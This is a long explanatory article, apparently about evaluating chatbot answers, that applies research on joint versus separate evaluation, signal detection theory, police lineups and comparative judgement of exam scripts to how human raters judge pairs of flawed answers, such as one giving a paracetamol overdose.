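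Hsee is also cautious about which way of judging is better. Seeing both options helps people find subtle differences and identify the option that is objectively better. Yet people usually consume things one at a time, so separate judgements may predict satisfaction better. A critic who reads two versions of a novel might recommend one even though readers, who will see only one version, would enjoy the other more. Chatbot users also usually see only one answer, so separate grades may predict how much they like it. However, users can be satisfied with an answer that contains an error, such as a wrong dose.

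### How far this carries over to answers

These results seem to contradict the earlier illustration, in which a fluent answer with a rarely noticed overdose won 76% of choices. Hsee's experiments suggest that comparing options should help people weigh attributes that are hard to judge, and an overdose is hard for a layperson to judge.

The difference is that Hsee's questionnaire gave students the figures, so they did not have to count a dictionary's entries or measure a CD player's distortion themselves. They also knew whether a higher or lower figure was better, which Hsee and colleagues explicitly assume. They lacked only a sense of how good a particular figure was, and seeing a second option gave them one.

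A rater reading paracetamol answer B has to notice the dose and suspect that it is wrong. Seeing the "8" in answer A may prompt that suspicion, but the rater can't assume that more tablets are better, as they could with dictionary entries, so they still have to look up the limit.

How much a second answer helps should therefore depend on what it contains. The table applies Hsee's reasoning to four kinds of hidden flaw. Its entries are expectations, not experimental results.

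| Hidden flaw in one answer | What the other answer contains | Expected effect of seeing both |
|---|---|---|
| It omits an important warning | The warning | Large benefit: the rater sees what is missing and knows that including it is better |
| It gives a wrong dose | A different dose | Benefit if the rater checks; otherwise a guess |
| It states a false fact | Nothing on that subject | Little or no benefit |
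| It gives a wrong dose | The same wrong dose | No benefit, and possibly false reassurance |

Omissions are most like the dictionary experiment, where a torn cover lost its influence once people could compare the number of entries. Someone reading a list of three side effects has no obvious reason to suspect that a fourth is missing, but will notice its absence if the other answer includes it. A confident false statement that the other answer doesn't mention is least like the experiment, because comparison gives the rater no evidence of the error to weigh against good prose. If comparison reveals no more important difference, the more obvious defect will probably still decide the choice.

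### Shared features drop out

In the cancellation-and-focus model, people compare two options by starting with one and looking for each of its features in the other. Shared features cancel out, and people focus on the features that only the starting option has.

The model implies that reversing the order of comparison should reverse the choice, because the starting option's own features get the most attention. That option gains when each option has its own good features and loses when each has its own bad features. Experiments by the psychologists who proposed the model support these predictions, although the effect depends on factors such as how the options are presented and how motivated people are.

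Suppose a rater reads two flawed answers and checks the second against the first. If the two answers share their good points but differ in their errors, the second should do worse than it deserves. Showing half the raters the opposite order would balance this effect across the group, but each choice would still depend partly on the order.

Psychological cancellation happens in the rater's attention, whereas in the Bradley-Terry formula a shared flaw cancels even if every rater notices it. A rater who ignores what two answers have in common may overlook the shared overdose, even when the form has a label for two bad answers.

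Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, tested whether cancellation changes how attractive a pair seems as a whole. Some participants chose between options that shared their bad features but had different good ones. Others chose between options that shared their good features but had different bad ones. Everyone could put off the choice, and more people did so when the bad features were unique than when the good features were. In a further study, people who had chosen from a pair with unique bad features were more likely to switch when a new option appeared.

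This result is worrying for medical answers. Two answers might both recommend twelve tablets when the limit is eight, but one includes a useful warning about alcohol and the other good advice about children. Another two might both give the correct limit, but one has spelling mistakes and the other a rambling introduction. If raters disregard the features that the answers in each pair share, they will see two good answers in the dangerous pair and two poor ones in the safe pair, and might use a "both bad" label more often for the safe pair.

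Time pressure may make people more likely to overlook flaws that both options share, depending on what they are asked. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports that hurried people pay more attention to unique features when they first consider which option to select. When they only had to decide whether to put off the choice, time pressure did not reduce their relative attention to shared features. If both answers are flawed, this is a reason to ask raters whether either is acceptable before asking which is better, especially if they are paid by the item and so have a reason to hurry.

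### When both options look bad

Sokolova and Krishna's *Pick your poison* varied how good the available options seemed overall, whereas the experiments described above varied what people could compare. In each of its first three experiments, participants chose between one option with more of a good attribute and more of a bad one, and another with less of both. For example, one hotel might have a better rating but a higher price than the other.

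In both the lottery and hotel experiments, all participants chose between the same two options after seeing a third that became unavailable. In the lottery, they chose between a $9 ticket with a 9% chance of winning $150 and a $15 ticket with a 15% chance. Some had first seen a $20 ticket with a 4% chance, which made the remaining tickets look good, while others had seen a $4 ticket with a 20% chance, which made those same tickets look bad. In the hotel experiment, participants chose between a hotel rated 6.0 for $120 a night and one rated 6.5 for $140, after either a terrible hotel or a bargain had sold out.

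The third experiment changed the options themselves. In the attractive pair, one presidential candidate had a 55% chance of improving the economy and a 35% chance of making it worse, while the other had chances of 40% and 20%. In the unattractive pair, one candidate had a 35% chance of improving the economy and a 55% chance of making it worse, while the other had chances of 20% and 40%. Participants could also decline to vote.

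| Experiment | Participants | Chose the option with more good and more bad: unattractive pair | Chose the option with more good and more bad: attractive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 99 | 48% | 71% |
| Hotels | 98 | 18% | 37% |
| Presidential candidates | 402 | 46% of those who voted | 68% of those who voted |

In all three experiments, people were more likely to pick the option with the smaller drawbacks when both options looked poor. This sometimes led to worse choices. The more expensive lottery ticket had an average profit of $7.50, against $4.50 for the cheaper one, yet about half the participants passed it up after seeing the bargain. The hotel result was barely statistically significant. The candidate result was much stronger, and Sokolova and Krishna had registered their prediction in advance.

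Indifference probably does not explain these results. If people stopped caring when every option was bad and chose at random, the shares would move towards 50%, but for the hotels the share moved further from 50%. A fourth experiment, in which 804 people ranked nine online courses, gives stronger evidence that participants had not become indifferent. Bad features such as heavy workloads and high failure rates lowered a course's rank more when all the courses were poor (a weight of −0.58, against −0.43 when they were good), while good features had about the same weight in both groups (1.21 and 1.27).

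Raters choosing between poor answers may therefore favour the cautious one. Suppose one answer makes six useful points and three obvious errors, while another makes two useful points and one obvious error. The first should do better among strong answers than among weak ones. A refusal is an extreme case of the cautious answer, with almost nothing good or bad in it. The lottery and hotel experiments also suggest that the answers raters have recently read affect their judgements. An excellent answer earlier in a batch could make the next pair look poor and their errors seem more serious.

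This extra severity applies only to faults that people notice. Sokolova and Krishna gave participants every price and probability, but a rater comparing two answers may miss a fault. If the rater notices answer A's misspellings but not that answer B recommends an overdose, paying more attention to faults will count further against A.

### Choosing the better or rejecting the worse

Experiments that Eldar Shafir published in 1993 suggested that people's decisions between two options can depend on whether they are asked to choose one or reject one, even though choosing one means rejecting the other. In the best-known experiment, participants decided which of two divorced parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in almost every way. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related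 travel. Shafir calls an option with strong good and bad features "enriched" and a bland one "impoverished".

In Shafir's custody experiment, 64% of participants asked which parent to award custody to chose the enriched parent, who had both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. Of those asked which parent to deny custody to, 55% chose the same parent. The two figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the questions were equivalent. Shafir attributed this to compatibility, meaning that people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, and the enriched parent provides both. In a pair of flawed answers, a detailed answer with one bad error would be the enriched option, and a short, dull answer with a small omission would be the impoverished one.

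Later results were mixed. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people and found the original effect in two, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, also tested the custody problem and found an effect in the opposite direction, which FORRT's database entry on replications of the experiment, *Choosing versus rejecting*, describes as small.

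Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions are dated. When they asked people to rate each feature, the supposedly neutral parent looked rather good. "Reasonable rapport with the child," for example, scored 2.42 on a scale from −5 to 5. They wrote two new versions with features that suited the theory better.

| Version of the custody problem | Participants | Awarded custody to the enriched parent | Denied custody to the enriched parent | Total |
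|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Original wording, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| New features, Shafir and Cheek | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Original enriched parent against a revised rival, Shafir and Cheek | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

In 1995, Yoav Ganzach found the opposite of Shafir's result, with the enriched option more popular when people rejected than when they chose. Douglas Wedell pointed out in 1997 that the enriched options were more attractive overall than the alternatives in Shafir's problems, but less attractive in Ganzach's. A rival explanation is that choosing may magnify whatever preference people already have, a process Wedell called accentuation. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, argues that this fits the evidence better.

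One version of the argument relies only on noise. Suppose 70% of people prefer option A. If they make no mistakes when choosing, 70% choose it. If rejecting is harder and some people answer carelessly, perhaps only 60% keep A and 40% reject it. The percentages choosing and rejecting A then add up to 110%, although nobody has changed how they weigh good and bad features.

Noise of this kind can move a preference towards an even split but not past it, so it does not easily explain the results of Shafir and Cheek's first new version. In that version, 71% of people asked which parent to award custody chose the enriched parent, as did 57% of the 280 people asked which parent to deny it. With that many people, 57% is unlikely to be an even split distorted by chance. Compatibility therefore probably has some effect when the features are carefully chosen. Ganzach's proposed test would separate the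 two explanations better, because they predict opposite results when the enriched option is less attractive than its rival.

Asking raters which of two flawed answers to discard is not a safe substitute for asking which is better, and it may not reveal more errors. Laran and Wilcox found that people deciding which option to reject think more about the one they would not normally prefer. A rater inclined towards the fluent answer B would then look harder at A, even though the dangerous error is in B.

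### Choosing and rating with everything in view

Hsee varied the number of options while keeping the question the same. Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson instead varied the question, in 1997 experiments that Hsee and colleagues summarise. Everyone saw the same products together, but some people chose one while others rated how likely they were to buy each. People who chose tended to prefer cheaper products from weaker brands, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated tended to prefer more expensive products from stronger brands, such as a $179 Panasonic.

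Nowlis and Simonson's explanation, as Sokolova and Krishna summarise it, is that features that are easy to compare, such as price, count more in choices, while features with rich associations, such as brand, count more in ratings. In a pair of answers, spelling mistakes, length and the stated dose are easy to compare, while an impression of authority is more like a brand. If the analogy holds, a fluent, confident tone could help answer B more in side-by-side ratings than in a choice, while A's misspellings could hurt it more in a choice. Both features favour B, so the analogy gives no simple prediction about the winner.

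### Predictions for a flawed pair

Together, the experiments imply that the benefit of comparison should depend on the rater. A pharmacist grading answer B alone already knows that twelve tablets is too many, so seeing answer A should change little. Hsee's better-informed students were in a similar position because they knew what 0.01% distortion meant. A layperson who cannot look up the dose may notice that the answers disagree but will have to judge them by how well they are written. Comparison should help most when raters do not know the dose limit but have the time and a reason to check it.

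If both answers give the overdose, cancellation is another reason to prefer grading them separately, because comparing them encourages even an expert to focus on the remaining differences.

Showing two answers together and grading each one separately may distort the grades. Hsee and colleagues report an experiment by Hsee and Leclerc in which people found low-quality products more desirable when they saw them together than when they saw them alone, and high-quality products less desirable. Two poor answers could likewise get higher grades side by side than they would alone. This is hard to reconcile with Sokolova and Krishna's finding that people penalise faults more when all the options are poor. Both results may be right, since the first concerns how good each option seems and the second concerns which option people prefer, but they leave it unclear whether side-by-side grades for two flawed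 answers would be too generous or too harsh.

The experiments also differ in how much background information helped. Telling people the normal range of distortion made Hsee's reversal disappear. Telling people that microwave ovens cost between $99 and $299 did not remove the difference between choices and ratings in Nowlis and Simonson's experiments. Hsee and colleagues suggest that shoppers already knew roughly what a microwave costs, so they learned little from the range. A rubric may therefore make grades depend less on whether raters see one answer or two, without stopping raters from choosing one answer and grading the other higher.

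## Detection experiments: forced choice against yes-or-no answers and ratings

Someone judging paracetamol answer B has to find the flaw before weighing it, unlike the participants in the consumer experiments. Psychologists study tasks like this with signal detection theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the theory to 1950s research on signals in noisy communication channels. Researchers have since applied it to baggage screening and reading mammograms.

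### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory assumes that reading an answer gives the rater some evidence that something is wrong, and that a single number can represent the amount. Defective answers produce more evidence on average than sound ones, but the amount varies. A sound answer may contain an odd-looking number, or a tired rater may skim a defective one. In the standard version, the amounts of evidence from sound and defective answers follow two bell curves with the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures the rater's sensitivity. At a d′ of 0, the rater cannot tell defective answers from sound ones.

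The rater also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence above which they say "defect". If the curve for sound answers is centred on 0 and the criterion is c, then:

Share of defective answers flagged (hits) = Φ(d′ − c)

Share of sound answers flagged (false alarms) = Φ(−c)

The table shows three raters, each with a d′ of 1. A strict rater has a low criterion because they need little evidence to mark an answer down.

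| Rater | Criterion | Defective answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Correct verdicts if half the answers are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Lenient | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% |

The strict rater catches three times as many defects as the lenient one but is no better at telling good answers from bad. To measure sensitivity, a researcher needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z is the inverse of Φ. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, give the example of someone who accepts 20 of 25 well-formed sentences but also 10 of 25 badly formed ones. The first figure alone would make this person's judgement look better than it is. This person's d′ is about 1.1, and they lean towards accepting.

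The best criterion depends on how common defects are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Landy's general rule, applied to these curves, gives:

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Here β is the ratio of sound to defective answers, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose one answer in ten is defective and d′ is 1. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a rater should flag only 4% of the defective answers, because most further alarms would be false. If missing an overdose is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the rater should flag 90% of the defective answers and 62% of the sound ones. Landy notes that people are poor at finding the best criterion when the target is very rare or very common.

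### Why forced choice is more accurate when one answer is sound

If a rater knows that exactly one of two answers has a defect, they don't need a criterion. They can reject whichever answer seems more suspect. Let X be the evidence from the defective answer and Y the evidence from the sound one. The difference X − Y averages d′. Each has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add even under subtraction, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right whenever the difference is positive:

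P(correct in a forced choice) = Φ(d′/√2)

This is Thurstone's law with equal spreads and no correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, half of them defective, the best criterion lies midway between the curves, at d′/2. The rater then flags Φ(d′/2) of the defective answers and passes the same share of the sound ones:

P(correct in yes-or-no) = Φ(d′/2) at best

At a d′ of 1, observers answer correctly 76% of the time in forced-choice tasks and 69% in yes-or-no tasks. At a d′ of 2, the figures are 92% and 84%.

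Part of the advantage comes from reading two answers instead of one. But a rater who gives a yes-or-no verdict on each answer does no better than 69% at picking out the defective one. In 43% of pairs the two verdicts are the same, so they don't show which answer looked worse, and the analyst has to guess. If the rater instead graded both answers on a fine scale and used it consistently, the analyst could compare the grades and get back to 76%.

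Real data fit the formula fairly well. In *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, a study of recognition memory, younger adults correctly said "yes" to 80% of the items they had seen and wrongly said "yes" to 35% of the items they had not. Those averages imply a d′ of about 1.2 and a forced-choice score of about 81%, compared with an actual score of 84%.

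### When both answers are defective

The formula for forced choice assumes that one answer is sound. If both have defects, with sensitivities (d′) of dA and dB, the rater prefers B with probability Φ((dA − dB)/√2). Only the difference in sensitivity matters, so two equally noticeable defects produce an even split, whether they are glaring or nearly invisible. If A's misspellings have a d′ of 3 and B's overdose has a d′ of 0.5, raters prefer B 96% of the time. The model does not include how harmful each defect is, so it does not account for raters who notice both and reject B because it is dangerous.

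The table compares the two methods at a d′ of 1 for every defect. It assumes that yes-or-no raters use the midpoint criterion and judge the two answers independently.

| Pair | Forced choice | A yes-or-no verdict on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| One sound, one defective | Picks the sound answer 76% of the time | Both verdicts right 48% of the time |
| Both defective | Always passes a defective answer | Flags both 48% of the time |
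| Both sound | Always passes a sound answer | Clears both 48% of the time |

Yes-or-no verdicts are mediocre in every row, but unlike a forced choice, they can show that both answers in a pair are flawed.

### Forced choice and ratings of the same images

*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) compared rating and pairwise comparison directly, using ten photographs, each with three levels of compression and three levels of artificial sharpening. Seventeen people rated images on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "bad", seeing each image either alone or immediately before or after the original. Eleven people saw two versions side by side and either picked the better one or marked how much better it was. Everyone repeated the task three times.

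All four methods ranked the images almost identically, but some needed more judgements than others to do so reliably. The table gives the typical number of judgements needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two compression levels, and how many comparisons of two versions most people could finish in half an hour.

| Method | Judgements needed, larger difference | Judgements needed, smaller difference | Comparisons in 30 minutes |
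|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one image | 38 | 66 | 65 |
| Rating an image and the original | 27 | 36 | 40 |
| Forced choice | 26 | 29 | 170 |
| Marking the size of the difference | 26 | 48 | 130 |

Forced choice was significantly more sensitive than either kind of rating, and also the fastest. Ratings did not improve significantly when people saw the original as well as the test image, which suggests that what people were asked mattered more than how many images they saw. However, the two images appeared one after the other, so the result is weak evidence about ratings made side by side. Mantiuk and colleagues also warn that rating single images may work better when the differences are larger.

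Both photographs in each of these pairs had compression flaws, and forced choice was the best method for ranking them. But for one photograph of sailing boats, even forced choice would have needed more than 2,700 judgements to separate the two lightest levels of compression, because people could hardly see the difference.

Changing the available responses can change radiologists' judgements even when the images are presented in the same way. Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997), in *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, showed three radiologists 140 side-by-side pairs of chest images, with one image in each pair heavily compressed. On a five-category scale, the radiologists rated the images comparable 88.5% of the time. When they had to pick one, they chose the uncompressed image 66.8% of the time.

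In *Subjective and Objective Assessment of Image Quality* (Good, Gur and colleagues, 1994), five radiologists judged 12 pairs of chest images that differed only in resolution. All five said the images were comparable in quality, and four felt they were "flipping a coin" when they chose. Yet they picked the sharper image in 50 of 60 choices (83%), so they may not have known that they could tell the images apart.

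A tie option would have hidden this ability. But "comparable" may have been the more useful verdict, since a radiologist can notice that one image is slightly sharper and still make the same diagnosis from both. Similarly, a 67% preference for one of two chatbot answers could come from a difference in punctuation.

### Police lineups without the culprit

In a typical police lineup, a witness sees one suspect among five or more "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, every possible identification is wrong. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, argue that witnesses tend to make relative judgements, choosing whoever in the group looks most like the culprit. Someone always fits that description, so a witness who judges this way cannot conclude that the culprit is absent. A witness making an absolute judgement would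 compare each person with their memory of the culprit and reject anyone who fell below a threshold.

The best evidence comes from an experiment Wells reported in 1993. His team staged a crime for 200 witnesses and told them all that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Half saw a lineup of six photographs that included the culprit's, and the rest saw only the other five.

| Lineup | Chose the culprit | Chose the most popular filler | Chose another filler | Chose nobody |
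|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54% | 13% | 12% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | – | 38% | 30% | 32% |

If all of the 54% had recognised the culprit, they would have chosen nobody once he was gone, and the last column would have risen to 75%. It rose to only 32%. Most of the culprit's votes went to innocent people instead, especially one filler. "It's hard to see that he's not there," Wells explained in a talk covered by APS's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*.

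Another possible explanation, besides relative judgement, is that witnesses may have been too willing to choose someone. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, describe an argument by John Wixted and Laura Mickes that seeing all the faces at once increases the pressure on witnesses to choose, which lowers their criterion for choosing and makes them more likely to pick a filler. A witness who compared each face only with memory, but accepted weak matches, might find two faces good enough and choose the second-best when the best one was removed. Under either explanation, a witness's choice is poor evidence that the culprit is in the lineup.

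Direct pairwise comparison has the same problem. In *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification*, 70 people compared pairs of faces from a lineup that did not include the culprit. Their choices still produced a ranking of the faces.

Witnesses make fewer false identifications when they are told that they may reject everyone in a lineup. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested this in 1981 with a staged crime. When witnesses believed that the culprit was in the lineup and had no "none of the above" option, 78% identified someone from a lineup without him. With a warning that he might be absent and a "none" option, 33% did. When the culprit was present, 87% of the witnesses given the warning and the option still identified him. Malpass and Devine changed the instruction and the form together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

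### Showing faces one at a time

In 1985, Rod Lindsay and Wells proposed a further remedy, the sequential lineup, in which the witness sees one face at a time and decides on each before seeing the next. Because a better match might still be coming, the witness can't simply choose the closest face and has to rely more on memory. McAdoo and Gronlund report that in Lindsay and Wells's experiment, witnesses identified the culprit in 58% of simultaneous lineups and 50% of sequential ones. False identifications of an innocent suspect fell from 43% to 17%, so the ratio of correct to false identifications rose from 1.3 to 2.9.

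That ratio can improve without any gain in sensitivity. The moderate and lenient raters described earlier both have a d′ of 1, but the moderate rater makes 2.2 hits for each false alarm and the lenient rater makes 4.6. Witnesses can improve the ratio in the same way by becoming more cautious about identifying anyone.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves separate raters' sensitivity from their strictness. An ROC curve plots hits against false alarms as the criterion changes, so raters who differ only in strictness lie on the same curve, and more sensitive raters lie on a higher one. To draw the curve for lineups, researchers first count only the most confident identifications, then gradually add the less confident ones.

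Laura Mickes and colleagues were the first to compare the two kinds of lineup in this way, and they unexpectedly found that simultaneous lineups were better. Later laboratory studies have not always found a difference, but every significant difference has favoured simultaneous lineups, according to *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025).

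Two studies compared simultaneous lineups, which show all the faces together, with sequential lineups, which show them one at a time. For 348 real witnesses in Houston, d′, a measure of how well witnesses distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones, was 2.93 with simultaneous lineups and 2.03 with sequential ones. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so these figures come from a statistical model, which also estimated that 65% of the suspects were innocent. In a laboratory study of 6,230 people by Ayala and colleagues, where the researchers knew who was guilty, the figures were 1.96 and 1.69. Witnesses in that study picked the culprit from 64% of simultaneous lineups and 56% of sequential ones. When the culprit was absent, 40% picked someone from a simultaneous lineup and 42% from a sequential one, so showing faces one at a time did not reduce mistaken picks.

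The dispute continues, partly because "sequential" covers different procedures. The witnesses in Houston and in Ayala's study saw every face, whereas Lindsay and Wells's procedure stopped at the first identification. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* uses a model designed for the stopping rule and finds no systematic difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of lineup. The choice of measure also matters, because the area under an ROC curve and d′ can rank the procedures differently, as *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* explains. The recent evidence gives little support to the claim that sequential lineups make witnesses more sensitive, and it is less certain whether simultaneous lineups do.

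One proposed reason for an advantage of simultaneous lineups is that witnesses who see all the faces together can ignore the features the faces share. If every man in the lineup has a beard, the beard doesn't help to identify the culprit. This resembles the cancellation of shared features in consumer choice, but here it helps, because the task is to tell the faces apart.

### What carries over to judging answers

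The lineup results suggest that raters can see two answers together without losing sensitivity if they can reject both. Some public leaderboards offer a "both are bad" vote for this purpose. But the radiologists' many "comparable" ratings show that an extra option can also hide small, real differences. This is another reason to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable before making them choose between the two.

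A witness's rejection of a lineup is useful but inconclusive evidence that the culprit is absent. In the simultaneous lineups of Ayala's study, 60% of witnesses chose nobody when the culprit was absent, and 20% chose nobody when he was present. Some people may also reject a lineup because they can't remember the culprit's face. The WITNESS model, a computer simulation described in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, allows for this with two thresholds, one for identifying someone and a lower one for rejecting everyone, and anything between them counts as "do not know". A form for judging answers could likewise separate "neither is acceptable" from "I can't tell", which the "both bad" label described earlier combines.

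A comparison of formats that counts only the defects raters catch can't distinguish greater sensitivity from greater strictness. Suppose raters with a criterion of 1.5 catch the overdose in answer B 20% of the time, which implies a d′ of about 0.66. Telling them to be harsher might lower their criterion to 0.5. They would then catch 56% of overdoses, but they would also flag 31% of correct doses instead of 7%, and their sensitivity would be unchanged. Giving them the NHS limit should increase d′, so that they could catch more overdoses without rejecting more correct answers.

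Researchers therefore need to include sound answers in these tests and count the false alarms. Lineup research also suggests a way to check individual raters. In a 1984 experiment, Wells first showed some witnesses a "blank" lineup containing only people known to be innocent. According to Wells and colleagues, witnesses who rejected the blank lineup were far less likely to make a false identification in the real one later. Similarly, researchers could occasionally give raters a pair in which both answers contain a known error, without telling them it is a test.

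## Examination experiments: comparing scripts against marking them

Examination researchers have planted known flaws in scripts (students' written answers to an exam paper) to see how examiners rank them. A blank and a wrong answer usually both earn no marks, so a researcher can replace one with the other without changing a script's total. If examiners then rank the two versions differently, they are responding to something the marks don't measure.

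### From pairs of scripts to a scale

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces of work and answers one broad question, such as "The better writing?" (Jones and Davies, 2023, *Comparative judgement in education research*). Judges go by their overall impression instead of checking each answer against a mark scheme, as examiners normally do, and they get no instructions on how to weigh spelling against argument.

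Organisers usually collect about ten comparisons for every script. For 100 scripts, that means 1,000 comparisons out of 4,950 possible pairs, with each script appearing about 20 times. A computer then fits the Bradley-Terry model. It starts with a rough strength for each script, calculates the script's expected wins, and multiplies the strength by actual wins divided by expected wins. Suppose a script of strength 1 has faced scripts of strength 1 ten times and scripts of strength 3 ten times. Its expected wins are 5 against the first group and 2.5 against the second. If it won 9 in total, its strength rises to 9/7.5 = 1.2. The computer repeats this for every script until the strengths stop changing. A script's score is the logarithm of its strength, in units called logits.

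Each score has a standard error, which depends on how close the contests were:

SE = 1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) )

Comparisons between closely matched scripts provide more information. Twenty comparisons that a script has a 50% predicted chance of winning give a standard error of 0.45 logits, whereas twenty with a 91% chance give 0.78.

Organisers can anchor the scale by including scripts that already have official grades. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that the company has used comparative judgement to assess nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017.

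### Chemistry scripts with the marks held constant

Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, ran the first controlled experiment on what sways these judges. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* (Bramley, 2009) used 40 scripts from a chemistry GCSE, an exam that students in England take at about 16. Bramley made two versions of each script that differed in one feature, and tested four features on ten scripts each.

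To test the effect of blanks, he chose five scripts with many unanswered questions and filled the gaps with wrong answers from other students who had the same total mark. In five scripts with few gaps, he removed wrong answers. The changes affected about four of the 39 sub-questions in the best scripts and as many as 13 in the weakest. Colleagues copied out both versions of each script in the same handwriting, keeping the crossings-out and misspellings.

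Six examiners from the panel that set the paper's grade boundaries ranked the scripts in packs of four, without seeing any marks. Each examiner saw both versions of every script, one in each half of the session, and didn't know there were two versions. Bramley treated each ranking of four as six pairwise comparisons and converted the resulting scores into marks.

| Change to the script, with the total mark unchanged | Average effect, in marks | p-value |
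|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | +2.0 | 0.11 |
| More of the marks from "good chemistry" questions | +1.9 | 0.04 |
| More of the marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | +1.2 | 0.20 |
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | +1.0 | 0.21 |

Blanks had the largest effect, but it was not statistically significant on this test, while the smaller effect of "good chemistry" was. This is partly because Bramley had predicted the direction of the other three effects, which halves their p-values, but had made no prediction about blanks.

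He also ran a second test, in which the effect of blanks was clearly significant (p = 0.004). That test allows only for uncertainty in how the examiners ranked these ten scripts, whereas the first also allows for variation in the effect between scripts. The effect varied a good deal, although eight of the ten scripts did better with wrong answers than with blanks. The examiners probably penalised blanks in at least some of these scripts, but ten scripts are too few to show how far the result would hold for others.

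When Bramley asked the examiners about blanks, two said that they gave a worse impression than wrong answers, and two suggested the opposite.

### A second test in physical education

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, ran a similar experiment with ten experienced examiners and a GCSE paper in physical education, also marked out of 60. The task was harder because each pack of four contained two scripts from 2018 and two from 2019, and the questions differed between years. To test the effect of blank answers, the researchers removed wrong answers from ten scripts, leaving between six and fourteen questions unanswered. They made the handwriting easier to read in another ten, corrected the language in ten more, and tidied up crossings-out and text outside the answer space in a final ten. Each judge saw only one version of each altered script.

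The table gives the results. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Chambers and Cunningham report.

| Change to the script | Average effect, in marks | 95% range | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 | 0.026 | 0.84 |
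| More legible handwriting | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 | 0.054 | 0.70 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 | 0.444 | 0.25 |
| Tidier appearance | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 | 0.776 | 0.09 |

Only the effect of blanks was significant. With four tests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low by luck. But Bramley's experiment had already pointed in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

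The results of the two experiments are also closer than they appear when measured in marks (two versus five). The effect was 0.81 logits in chemistry and 1.04 in physical education. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that judges comparing the two versions directly would have chosen the one with wrong answers 69% of the time in chemistry and 74% in physical education. The effect in marks was larger in physical education mainly because one logit was worth about 5 marks there and about 2.5 in chemistry, as the same gap in marks produced less lopsided choices in physical education.

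Chambers and Cunningham conclude that their spelling result, together with earlier research, is strong evidence that spelling does not affect these judgements. Their own data are weaker evidence, since the range includes an effect of nearly five marks. The result for appearance is even less clear. Experienced examiners may be good at ignoring misspellings when the mark scheme gives no credit for spelling, but ten scripts cannot rule out a moderate effect.

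The researchers also watched each judge for about half an hour over a video call and asked them to think aloud. Seven mentioned missing answers, six handwriting, five crossings-out or other untidiness, and four spelling or grammar. Some tried to balance missing answers against the quality of the answers given. One said of a complete script, "They filled everything in, but the quality isn't there." Another went back to a script with many gaps because the answers it did contain were "pretty good". In a survey afterwards, one judge reported trying to ignore handwriting, and another admitted it could have affected their judgements.

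Judges' comments are only a rough guide to what influenced them, because half mentioned untidiness, which had no detectable effect. Poor handwriting is also a different kind of flaw from a blank answer. A judge who can't read an answer can't tell whether it is right, so some of the penalty for handwriting may be reasonable.

### Missed errors or credit for trying

The results for blanks are consistent with judges penalising visible flaws more than hidden ones. A judge who sees every blank but misses some of the wrong answers will think the complete script has fewer flaws.

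Judges may notice that an answer is wrong and still give the student some credit for trying. Chambers and Cunningham raise this possibility and suggest that blanks may look like stronger evidence of gaps in a student's knowledge, but they describe both explanations as speculative. A wrong answer can also show partial knowledge that the mark scheme doesn't reward. For example, a student who names the wrong heart valve at least knows that the question is about the heart.

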